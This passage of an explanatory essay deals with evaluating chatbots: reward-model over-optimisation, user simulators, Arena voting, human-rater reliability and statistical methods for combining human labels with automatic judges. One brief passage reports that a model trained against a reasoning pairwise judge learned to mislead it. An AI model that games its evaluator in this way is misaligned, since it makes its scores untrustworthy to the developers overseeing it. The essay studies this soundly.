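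In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this with simulated labels for 1,000 instructions per round. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the gains diminished after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Old labels therefore remain useful, but each round still needs 1,000 new ones. With three people judging each comparison, four rounds would take 12,000 judgments.

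Repeated retraining can work in a commercial product, at least by the product's own measures. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's social chat models, with reward models based on human annotations and users' behaviour. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, with one measure rising by up to 19.4%. But engagement isn't the same as quality, and the GPT-4o update also did well in A/B tests. Retraining also makes the judge less useful for measuring progress, because scores from different versions of the judge may not be comparable.

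Pairwise rewards need no extra labels if a language model makes the comparisons, but they take more computation. Comparing every pair in a group of eight replies takes 28 judgments instead of eight, and training took Liu, Yu and colleagues about six times as long. Motwani and colleagues got better stories using pairwise rewards. But in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, pairwise judges that didn't reason still led to over-optimisation, and a model trained with a reasoning pairwise judge again learned to mislead it.

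Changing the criteria during training also requires no new ratings, though somebody has to write them. Motwani and colleagues added criteria gradually and used 1,500 human judgments to check the result. Even more detailed criteria may not prevent over-optimisation. When Liu, Yu and colleagues gave a judge a separate rubric for each request, its agreement with the gold judge rose from 0.88 to 0.90, but systems trained with that judge still over-optimised.

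The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that penalising divergence from the original generator had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise peak quality. To know when to stop, developers need a measure of quality other than the judge's score, which keeps rising after quality peaks. If people prefer a new version to the previous one 55% of the time, developers need about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, or 7,800 to check ten versions. Stopping early can't help if quality never rises, as in most of Wang's experiments.

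## Judging a whole conversation instead of one reply

Most of the judges described so far either scored a reply to a fixed conversation or read a conversation that had already ended. People who use a chatbot care about the whole conversation, and its course depends partly on what they say. A new system has had no conversations with people yet, so a judge has nothing to read.

### The user's half of the conversation

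Let a conversation c consist of a user's messages m₁, m₂, … and a system's replies r₁, r₂, …, and let Q(c) be its quality. The quality of a system s is then

J(s) = average of Q(c) over users and the conversations they have with s

The probability that a user u and the system have a particular conversation is a product over its turns:

P(c) = ∏ P_u(mₜ | everything said before) · P_s(rₜ | everything said before)

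The second factor is no obstacle, because a developer can draw as many replies from the system as necessary. The first factor describes how people respond. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) calls the user the "transition function" of the conversation, because the user's reaction determines what situation the system faces next. To estimate J(s) by running new conversations without people, a developer needs a user simulator, a model that takes the conversation so far and produces the user's next remark, which makes it a dialogue generator too.

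An invented example shows how much can depend on it. A user writes, "I have to give a speech at my sister's wedding." System A replies with three tips, and system B asks which story about the sister the user would most like to tell. Suppose that conversations in which the user goes on to tell a story are worth 4.5 out of 5, and all others 3.0:

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of the reply on its own | 4.1 | 4.0 |
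| Real users who tell a story | 30% | 80% |
| Average quality with real users | 3.45 | 4.20 |
| Average quality with a simulator that tells a story 90% of the time | 4.35 | 4.35 |

Reply A scores slightly higher than reply B when each is judged on its own, but B is much better in use. With the overly cooperative simulator, both systems score too high, and the scores don't distinguish between them.

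A shrewd judge of single replies might prefer B's question because the judge predicts that the user will answer with a story. This only requires estimating the 30% and the 80%, which is easier than writing the stories. The shortcut becomes less useful over a longer conversation, because the system's next reply depends on what the user's story says.

The strongest argument that judging is as hard as generating comes from using simulators to judge whole conversations. In a casual chat, where both sides have the same role, a simulator that behaved exactly like a person could take the chatbot's place. Simulating may even be harder, since a simulator has to be vague, bored or mistaken as often as people are, while a chatbot needs only one good reply. However, a developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better can use an imperfect simulator, as long as its errors don't change which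 one ranks higher.

### Self-play and live chat

Early chatbots differed so much in quality that even a very crude simulator was somewhat useful. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) evaluated 12 chatbots in three ways. Crowd workers compared replies to fixed contexts, other people chatted with a bot for at least three turns before rating it, and each bot talked to itself.

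Comparisons of single replies were unreliable, with a median kappa between workers of only 0.18 for bots trained on film dialogue and 0.12 for those trained on Reddit. Judging single replies also missed obvious faults. For example, "i'm sorry" looks like a fine reply to "you're weird", but in the live chat the same bot had already answered "no" to a user who felt sad, then apologised twice and added that it didn't want to know.

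In self-play, each bot held 100 ten-turn conversations with itself. The researchers scored these with a formula that weighted features such as sentiment, similarity in meaning between consecutive remarks, and the number of questions. For each bot, they fitted the weights to people's ratings of the other 11. The scores had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the ratings from live chats, while the correlations for earlier automatic metrics were below 0.5. But with only 12 bots, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9.

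In self-play, which Deriu and Cieliebak also used to collect conversations for AutoJudge, a bot only has to respond to remarks it might have made itself. Self-play can therefore show that a bot repeats itself, but not that it responds badly when a user is rude or changes the subject.

### Language models in the role of the user

Most simulators are now large language models instructed to act as a user. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports the best results for them. It collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine assistants, about either a mathematics problem or a document the worker wanted to write. The workers rated the assistants. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations and also rated the assistants in those.

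The table shows how closely its ratings followed the workers' ratings, as Spearman correlations over 27 groups (nine assistants, each at three levels of difficulty or with three types of document):

| What GPT-4o rated | Mathematics | Documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated conversations, user's goal and background only | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulated conversations, with the best user profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
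| The real conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The rater is the same in every row, so the differences come from the conversations. GPT-4o was better at reading a real conversation than at simulating the user in one. The profiles, which described traits such as message length and how the user gave feedback, narrowed the gap. But the researchers had extracted them from the real conversations, so the simulation relied partly on information from real users.

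Some of the remaining gap would probably appear even if a second group of people replaced the simulator, because users differ so much. In 35% of the 34 pairs of workers who discussed the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, only one worker reached the right answer. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a real one.

A larger comparison used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. Language models normally play the customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play them instead, with the same 165 tasks and the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which made its job easier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49% of its messages and brief in 1%,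 while people were polite in 15% and brief in 29%. Simulators also volunteered details, such as order numbers, that people left out.

The best of 31 simulators scored 76.0 on a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. When the researchers told one simulator how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The people in this study were also playing customers from a written description, so real customers may differ from simulators even more.

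*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulators inflate success by varying amounts, so developers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number. Changing only the model that played the customer moved one agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The paper also tested the agent with people in the United States on 18 tasks, spread evenly over six levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with these people and 50% of the time with simulated users. The two overall rates are close because overestimates at some levels partly offset underestimates at others. The gap at each level averaged 15.1 points.

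Chance explains some of that gap. The researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, so a task may have failed all five times by chance. But they compared every group of people with the same simulated runs, and the gap was 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. A simulator can therefore be a better substitute for some users than for others.

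### Good assistants and good users

In *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), a stronger language model was sometimes worse at simulating users than a weaker one. In one test, the simulated user asked a quiz question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, in the role of the user, avoided answering its own question only 39% of the time, compared with 80% for the weaker GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o was also worse at ending a conversation when the real user had ended it. It did better on other tests, such as varying its opening messages. The results show that assisting users and simulating them are separate skills, but they don't establish that better assistants always make worse simulators. Zhou, Sun and colleagues similarly found that, outside the GPT series, a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it simulated users.

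Naous and colleagues therefore trained a model, UserLM, to write the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. It stayed in role 94% of the time in the quiz test. When UserLM replaced GPT-4o as the user in 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

They regard the lower figure as more realistic, but no people did the same tasks, and UserLM often added demands that weren't part of the task. In the customer-service study, UserLM resembled people less than GPT-4o did and sometimes introduced itself as the agent. Agents also succeeded less often with UserLM than with people, so a simulator can make a test harder without making it more realistic.

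Suh and colleagues have better evidence that training on real users helps, because people judged the outcome. They trained copies of one small assistant to score well with the same language-model judges, and changed only the simulated user. With a role-playing simulator, the assistant's average score in conversations with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when people compared it with the untrained assistant on writing tasks, they preferred it only 50.6% of the time. When the simulator was trained on WildChat, people preferred the resulting assistant 58.1% of the time. In further tests with language-model judges, a larger role-playing simulator brought no clear improvement, but a larger trained simulator did.

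So what is missing seems to be data from people, not general ability. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators often reproduce human behaviour better than prompted ones, but are harder to adapt to new kinds of user or new assistants. That is a drawback for developers who want to test a new assistant.

### Reacting to what the system does

A simulator used to compare systems mainly has to react differently to better and worse behaviour, so constant politeness may do little harm. In the wedding example, the simulator failed because it told a story equally often whatever the system had said.

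*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) reports a real case of this. Simulators wrote the user's next message in WildChat conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right, and it sometimes disputed the opinion it was supposed to hold. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back far more often than real users, at 43.4% after a challenge and 23.6% after an endorsement, but like them it pushed back more after a challenge. It might therefore be more useful for comparing two assistants, even though Luna's overall rate was closer to that of real users.

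Simulators also do a poor job of imitating people who lose interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in each conversation, a simulator wrote the customer's next message. For customers who eventually paid, the simulated messages were fairly similar to the real ones. For those who didn't, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers appeared to be considering the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers, so a test with this simulator would make a pushy agent look more effective than it is. Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient made its messages less keen on average, but shifted the error to customers who did buy.

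*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such errors change rankings. The study had six simulators each rank nine agents that build things such as web apps and games, then compared each ranking with one based on real users' satisfaction. The best simulator, from *SimulatorArena*, had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the real users' ranking. If there were no ties, it put 6 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like real users by the study's other measures, but its correlation was only 0.44, or 10 pairs in the wrong order.

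One of their examples suggests how this can happen. A simulated user asked two agents for a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered both images, while the other only wrote prompts that the user could paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

### Reading the logs

If simulators are this unreliable, a developer can instead have a judge read conversations that real users have already had. Users often show what they think of a system without filling in a form, by thanking it, correcting it, repeating themselves or giving up. For their ranking of the nine agents, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had a language model read about 1,000 real sessions per agent and label each user's reactions as acceptance, correction, rejection and so on.

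This rebuts much of the argument that judging dialogue is as hard as generating it. Judging a whole conversation requires a user simulator only if no people have taken part, and in *SimulatorArena* GPT-4o performed best when reading conversations. But someone still has to talk to the system first, which is a problem when the system is new.

In principle, logs from an old system A can be used to estimate the quality of a new system B:

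J(B) = average over A's conversations of Q(c) · ∏ P_B(rₜ | everything said before) / P_A(rₜ | everything said before)

The probabilities of the users' replies are the same for both systems and cancel out, so the formula needs no simulator. It gives more weight to conversations in which A replied as B would, but there may be hardly any of these. Suppose that at every turn A gives tips 80% of the time and asks a question 20% of the time, and B does the reverse. B asks a question at every turn in about a third of its five-turn conversations. A does this in one conversation out of 3,125, so a log of 1,000 probably contains no example. Real replies vary far more than this, and if A never says what B would say, we can't learn from A's logs how people would respond to it.

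Waiting until both systems have users doesn't fully solve the problem, because different kinds of people may choose each one. Suppose system A succeeds with 50% of hard requests and 90% of easy ones, and system B with 40% and 80%. If 80% of A's requests are hard but only 20% of B's are, A succeeds 58% of the time and B 72%, although A is better at both kinds of request. Assigning users to systems at random removes this bias, but it means trying the new system on people.

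Logs are also hard to interpret when users stop replying. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues count the end of a session as a sign of satisfaction, which makes sense if the user got what they wanted. But customers in Chen's study often stopped because they had lost interest, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that many people left after expressing negative feelings. The main figures in Huang's study cover only users who replied, although real users left slightly more often after a challenge.

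Neither a user's opinion nor an automatic check can be treated as the truth about whether a conversation went well. Of the conversations that failed the automatic check in the customer-service study, people considered 70.6% successful. Of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check tests whether the agent made the right changes to a database. Customers can't see those changes, so they may leave happy with the wrong booking. The check can also be wrong, because it may reject a valid solution or pass one that leaves the customer without help.

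Records of what happened afterwards can settle some of these cases. Of the 2,790 conversations in Chen's data, 793 ended in a verified payment, which is much firmer evidence than a friendly message. A payment shows that the agent made a sale, but the customer may still not have found a partner.

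## What follows for human evaluation

Liu and colleagues concluded that if learning to judge dialogue is no easier than learning to generate it, researchers must always use human evaluation. That conclusion also assumes that no program can generate good dialogue, which seemed safe to assume in 2016. If the two tasks are equally hard, anyone who can build a good generator should also be able to build a good judge. Large language models have since made it possible to build both.

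If judging dialogue is as hard as generating it, relying on human evaluation was therefore justified only while neither problem had a solution. If judging is harder, good generators might arrive long before good automatic judges. Even then, human evaluation would "always" be needed only if no program could ever judge dialogue well, and the hypothesis doesn't claim that.

Even if judges improve as fast as generators, they may lag behind the system being evaluated. Developers most want to evaluate their newest system, but the available judges come from existing models, which may be worse at conversation. If judging is as hard as generating, such a judge may not detect what makes the new system better.

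Even if judging dialogue is easy, human evaluation is still necessary. A judge's score is a prediction of human opinion, so its accuracy can only be checked against human opinions. What people look for also changes as chatbots improve. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* notes that early systems struggled with fluency and relevance, and predicts that evaluations of newer ones will focus on qualities such as coherence over a long conversation.

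### Why a judge needs repeated checks

A learned judge of dialogue needs frequent checks against human ratings because its errors can depend on which system it assesses. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that such errors can completely reverse a ranking.

Suppose a judge marks two systems on 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own. The judge gets 80 right. System A gets the same 80 right and five more, and system B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. A's 15 wrong answers all match the judge's, so the judge counts them as correct and gives A 95. B has only five such answers and gets 85, although it is the better system.

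Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this with real models. Llama-3-70B, which answers 79% of the questions correctly on the multiple-choice test MMLU, got the order of the ten best models badly wrong when it marked their answers. Yet a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time kept the order almost perfectly, because its errors were random.

If a judge's verdicts agree with the truth a share *a* of the time, its errors can move a system's score by up to 1 − *a* in either direction. In the worst case, two systems can therefore be up to 2(1 − *a*) apart and still be ranked in the wrong order. At the 85% agreement that GPT-4 reached with human voters, that gap is 30 percentage points. Real judges usually do much better than this, but the agreement rate alone doesn't guarantee it.

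### How reliable human raters are

Human judgment is the standard for dialogue quality, but a single rating measures it poorly. The NSF report cites research in which different people's ratings of the same utterance often differed significantly. One team in a chatbot competition found that the same person's scores could vary with their mood. Researchers also lack shared definitions. The report lists three papers in which people rated the same quality under the names "fluency", "readability" and "grammaticality".

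Averaging helps, and a simple model shows how much. Let a reply's true score be its average over all possible raters, and let each rating add a random error. Let γ be the variance of that error divided by the variance of the true scores. If two separate panels of k people rate the same replies, their averages correlate at

1 / (1 + γ/k)

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, measured a γ of 1.00 when crowd workers rated the overall quality of summaries. At that γ, two individual raters would correlate at 0.5, two panels of five at 0.83 and two panels of ten at 0.91. In the 2016 study, two panels of about a dozen correlated at about 0.95, for which the formula gives a correlation of about 0.6 between two individuals.

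A developer who wants to check a judge on individual replies should have several people rate each reply. For estimating a chatbot's average quality, one rating for each of many replies works better. With γ = 1, the average from rating 1,000 replies once each has a third of the variance of the average from rating 200 replies five times each.

Averaging cannot remove errors that raters share, so the choice of raters matters. Trained experts usually agree with each other more than crowd workers do and can detect smaller differences, according to the NSF report, but they are harder to recruit. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess language models on executive decisions, describes two further drawbacks: another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers, and adding newer models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable.

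Experts and crowd workers may not be the people a chatbot is for. Real users have genuine reasons to talk to it, but researchers can't easily control what they do or repeat the experiment elsewhere. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues report that recent dialogue competitions abandoned their live human ratings as too unreliable, and describe the new method of human assessment they developed in response.

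### Rating or comparing, replies or conversations

The way researchers ask for an opinion can matter as much as whom they ask. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five evaluation methods on versions of the chatbot BlenderBot. Crowd workers played a character and exchanged six messages each with a bot. In some tests, they chose between two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. In others, they marked each reply from a single bot and rated the bot from 1 to 5 at the end. Other workers read two finished conversations and chose the speaker they would rather talk to.

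The main BlenderBot, which has 2.7 billion parameters, faced three opponents that Smith and colleagues expected it to beat. One was the same model without its minimum reply length. Another had only 90 million parameters. The last was equally large but had learned only from Reddit, without further training on dialogue. The table shows how often the main version won when the question was which bot people preferred:

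| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the Reddit model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a reply at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choose between two chats with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choose between two chats of a bot with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Mark each reply of one bot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate one bot after the chat | 58% | 60% | 71% |

For the two methods in which people rate one bot at a time, Smith and colleagues calculated win rates by comparing randomly drawn ratings of different bots.

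No method was best throughout. The difference in length was obvious in side-by-side comparisons but barely showed when people rated one bot at a time. Choosing replies during the chat worked best for comparisons with the Reddit model, whose replies often made little sense. Smith and colleagues suggest that such replies stand out more to a person in the middle of a conversation than to someone who reads it later.

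The 93% partly reflects the counting method, which excluded the opening reply, usually a greeting, and gave each conversation to the bot that won most of the other five turns. The main BlenderBot won 82% of those turns. If the turns were independent, it would win about 96% of conversations. But 82% is well above the 70% from comparing finished chats.

Ratings of single bots also depended heavily on the day, probably because different workers were available, so the researchers tested all four bots at the same time. A developer who rates one chatbot in March and another in June may be measuring a change in the raters. Workers' final ratings also tended to follow the later replies more closely than the earlier ones.

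Pairwise comparisons avoid some of this, but the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 4,950 for 100 chatbots. LLM judges can also either score single answers or compare pairs. Zheng and colleagues warn that a judge scoring single answers may miss subtle differences between two systems, and that its scores are likely to shift more than its comparisons when the judge model changes.

Smith and colleagues tested only three pairs of bots, too few to establish which method suits which kind of difference. But their results show that measured preferences depend on the procedure. The preference for longer replies might mean that people enjoy them more, or only that length looks impressive when two chats appear side by side. Adding raters wouldn't settle which, because they would all see the same display.

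### What Arena's votes measure

Visitors to Arena ask their own questions, and the site hides the models' names until after the vote. This avoids some problems of paid rating, since nobody has to play a character or imagine wanting an answer. Having many votes also keeps random error small. With 10,000, the margin of error on a win rate is about one percentage point.

People can also rig votes, and in early 2025 researchers reported that a few hundred rigged votes could skew the rankings. This is plausible for a model with few votes. If it has won half of 3,000 comparisons, 300 fake wins would raise its win rate to 54.5%, which adds about 32 points to its Elo rating. Hiding the models' names offers some protection, but not if a cheat can recognise a model from its replies.

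In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena. But visitors had rated a different version from the one Meta released to the public, so their votes, even if sincere, were not ratings of the released model. Arena changed its policies in response.

Companies also use the site to test models before release, and this can inflate ratings even when voters are honest. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions with 1,000 votes each and releases the one with the highest win rate. That win rate will be about 2.4 percentage points too high on average, because the company has picked the luckiest version. New votes after the release would correct the error, as long as the site doesn't simply add them to the old ones.

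Even an honest vote for the right model on Arena records only an immediate reaction to a reply, not whether the advice worked. Voters also choose whether to visit the site and what to ask. The votes are therefore strong evidence of what Arena's visitors prefer at first sight, but weaker evidence of what a hospital's patients or a shop's customers would find helpful.

### Combining people with a judge

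Developers can combine human ratings with a judge's scores so that the judge reduces the random error and its bias has no effect.

Suppose people rate n replies that a developer has drawn at random from a chatbot's conversations. A judge scores the same replies and also a much larger random set that nobody has rated. The combined estimate of the chatbot's quality is

estimate = ȳ − α(ḡ_sample − ḡ_all)

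Here ȳ is the average human score, ḡ_sample is the judge's average on the n rated replies, and ḡ_all is its average on the large set. The constant α determines the size of the correction. Statisticians call the judge's score a control variate.

For example, suppose people give 100 replies an average score of 3.6. The judge gives the same replies an average of 4.1, but its average over 10,000 replies is only 3.9, so it rates the sample 0.2 above the larger set. If α is 0.5, the estimate becomes 3.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 3.5. The judge can score higher than people do without affecting this correction, because the correction uses only the difference between the judge's two averages.

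Both of the judge's averages have the same expected value, so the correction is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed α. The choice of α affects only the random error. If the large set is so big that ḡ_all is practically exact, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(y) − 2α Cov(y, g) + α² Var(g)] / n

where y is the human score of a reply and g the judge's score. This is smallest when α = Cov(y, g) / Var(g). Putting that value into the formula gives

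variance = (1 − r²) · Var(y) / n

where r is the correlation between y and g. Without the judge, the variance would be Var(y)/n, so n ratings now do the work of n/(1 − r²):

| Correlation (r) | 100 ratings do the work of |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.436 | 123 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 |

ADEM's correlation of 0.436 with human ratings was measured across replies from several sources. The relevant correlation here is across replies from the chatbot under test. That correlation averaged only 0.130 when the source was new to ADEM. At that level, combining ADEM's scores with 100 human ratings would give an estimate as precise as 102 human ratings alone.

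The judge must also score far more replies than people do. If it scores N extra replies, r² · N/(N + n) replaces r² in the formula. With r = 0.8 and only 100 extra replies, 100 human ratings are equivalent to 147 instead of 278.

In practice, developers have to estimate α from the rated replies. Chaganty and colleagues show that this introduces a small bias that quickly becomes negligible as the sample grows.

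### What the combination saves in practice

Chaganty and colleagues tried the method on about 10,000 human judgments of machine-written summaries and answers to questions. It reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same automatic scores could guarantee a lower variance.

The automatic scores were part of the reason. On the question-answering task, 56% of the distinct answers were correct but scored below 0.5 on ROUGE-L, and for one system ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.31 with human judgment.

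The rest of the reason was disagreement among raters. Let ρ be the judge's correlation with the true scores, meaning the averages over all possible raters. The gain from using the judge is then

(1 + γ) / (1 + γ − ρ²)

Even a judge that correlates perfectly with people's ratings (ρ = 1) can't raise this above (1 + γ)/γ, which is 2 when γ is 1. Such a judge can still have a constant error, like scoring every reply half a point too high. Measuring that error requires human ratings, and each rating is noisy.

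The same limit applies to the table above. With γ = 1, a perfect judge correlates at only 0.71 with single ratings, so no judge can reach 0.8. A developer who wants 0.8 would need raters who agree more, or several raters for each reply, which makes each label more expensive.

Chaganty and colleagues estimate that a perfect metric would have cut the number of ratings needed to about a third, and that perfectly consistent raters would have cut it to about two-thirds. Having raters correct a summary and counting their changes made them more consistent, cutting the variance of rater error to a third, but each correction cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating. At those prices, if precision is measured relative to the spread in true quality, corrections would cost about 80% more than ratings for the same precision without a metric, and roughly the same as ratings with a perfect one.

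Language-model judges correlate better with people than ROUGE does, but the gains are often still modest. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses the same formula for them and describes r² as the share of human labels saved. When a judge picks the better of two replies from evenly matched chatbots, and errs equally often in both directions, its correlation with the human choice is

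r = 2a − 1

where a is the share of comparisons on which they agree. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences 68.34% of the time. That gives an r of 0.37, so 100 votes would do the work of about 116. At the 85% agreement that GPT-4 reached once ties and inconsistent verdicts were left out, they would do the work of 196.

#### Prediction-powered inference

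Statisticians have extended the idea into prediction-powered inference, which Arena co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos helped develop. Its simplest version sets α to 1. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this version as the judge's approval rate on unlabelled replies minus its average error on labelled ones.

Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 replies. On 200 other replies, it approves 78% and people approve 70%, so it overstates human approval by 8 points. Subtracting 8 points from 80% gives an estimate of 72% human approval for the 10,000 replies. If the judge and the people disagree on 16% of the 200 replies, the standard error of this estimate is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the human labels alone.

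When α is set to 1, a weak judge adds more noise than it removes. A later version, PPI++, chooses α from the data. In this example, it would give an estimate of 71% with a standard error of 2.6 points.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the method to comparisons between two systems that respond to the same inputs. The share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the judge's score differences and the human ones. A judge with a correlation of 0.63 therefore saves about 40% of the labels. A judge with a negative correlation can also help, because α can be negative.

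The number of human ratings a judge saves is a better reason for developers to choose it than its system-level correlation. ADEM ranked four systems almost perfectly, but that doesn't show how many ratings it would save in a comparison of two similar chatbots. Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested their approach on translation, where raters score outputs for the same source text. The approach transfers easily to single replies in fixed conversations, but less easily to live chats, where users say different things.

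The standard formulas also assume that earlier results don't affect which cases people label. A leaderboard may break this assumption by collecting more votes on pairs of models that seem closely matched. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version of the formulas for this situation.

### When the system is better than the judge

The same mathematics can put a number on the problem that equal difficulty leaves unsolved. Dorner and colleagues consider systems whose outputs are either good or bad, and a judge that approves or rejects each one. Let b be the share of the system's outputs that are good, and a the share of the judge's verdicts that are right. They prove that if the judge does no better at its task than the system does at its own, so that

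1/2 ≤ a ≤ b

then r² is at most 1/2. Since 1/(1 − r²) is then at most 2, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels, however many outputs it scores. The theorem covers every unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box and uses randomly chosen labels.

In their proof, Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér–Rao bound, a minimum for the variance of any unbiased estimate. The control-variate estimate reaches this minimum, so no unbiased correction can have lower variance under these conditions. They then use calculus to find the largest possible r².

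The most favourable case is a judge that never approves a bad output. Suppose 90 of a chatbot's 100 replies are good, and the judge classifies 90 of the 100 correctly. If it rejects all ten bad replies, its ten mistakes must be rejections of good ones, so half of its 20 rejections are wrong. Then r² is 4/9, and 100 labels give as precise an estimate as 180 would without the judge.

In general, 100 labels can replace at most 200 × b labels, which approaches 200 as the chatbot approaches perfection. Even very high agreement doesn't raise this limit. If both the chatbot and the judge are right 99% of the time, bad replies are so rare that the judge can make as many mistakes as there are bad replies.

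ADEM's correlation of 0.436 is well within this bound, since its square is 0.19. A correlation of 0.8, whose square is 0.64, exceeds it. So with yes-or-no scores, the judge must be right more often than the system it assesses for a developer to expect 100 human labels to give as precise an estimate as 278 would without the judge. Dorner and colleagues extend the bound to prediction-powered inference with judges that give probabilities. But the human labels must still be yes or no, so the theorem doesn't cover ratings from 1 to 5.

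The theorem also fits comparisons between chatbots less well than it seems to. In these comparisons, b is the share that a chatbot wins, which is a poor measure of how hard its task was. The theorem requires a to be at most b, so it doesn't apply when a chatbot wins 55% of the time and a judge agrees with voters 68% of the time. The judge still saves few labels in this case, because it predicts votes badly.

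In tests, savings above a factor of two were rare. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two for all six chatbots, though it came close for some. On MMLU, savings from yes-or-no judging exceeded a factor of two only when leading models assessed the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using a judge's probabilities increased the savings, but the factor remained below two when the judge assessed a model stronger than itself.

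#### The bound and the 2016 hypothesis

The limit is higher if judging is easier than generating. In a more general version of the theorem, if the judge makes at least ε times as many errors as the system, where ε is at most 1, the limit is 2/ε instead of 2. A judge that errs half as often as the system could reduce the labels needed to a quarter, and one that errs a tenth as often could reduce them to a twentieth.

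If judging is as hard as generating, in the sense that a judge errs as often as the system it assesses, using a judge can at most halve the number of human labels developers need, so it cannot replace people. If judging is much easier, a judge can reduce that number much further, but developers still need some human labels to find out whether it is easier.

The theorem also applies to cheap human raters. If crowd workers are less accurate at checking medical advice than a chatbot is at giving it, their majority vote can at best halve the number of labels needed from doctors. When the system is better than most people at a task, asking more people doesn't solve the problem unless they have the relevant knowledge or can see what happened afterwards.

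### Where developers still need people

A developer can rely on an automatic judge alone when mistakes do little harm or the differences to be detected are large. For example, a developer choosing from 625 versions of a chatbot can use the judge to discard the obviously bad ones before people rate the rest. Developers can also use it to detect sudden drops in quality during development, pick among a handful of replies, and check for specific features such as a change of tone. Before relying on the judge, someone should compare its ratings with people's on similar conversations.

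Evaluators need human ratings of a random sample, in addition to a judge's scores, to compare two similar versions of a system, publish a score or assess a new kind of system. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 780 human comparisons without a judge, about 675 with a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.37 with human ratings, and about 400 if the correlation is 0.7. A developer who trains a chatbot on the judge's scores also needs new human labels as training proceeds.

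The sample has to be random because a judge's difficult cases aren't typical. The NSF report describes an evaluator by Su and colleagues that requests human feedback when its rating is uncertain. This is good for catching individual mistakes, but the average of the human ratings would misrepresent the chatbot's quality unless the developer corrected for how the cases were chosen.

Human evaluation remains necessary for some questions. Only people who have talked with a chatbot can report whether it seemed to understand them, and simulated users poorly predict whether real users will lose patience and leave. People also have to decide what counts as good dialogue before anyone can write a rubric or collect labels.

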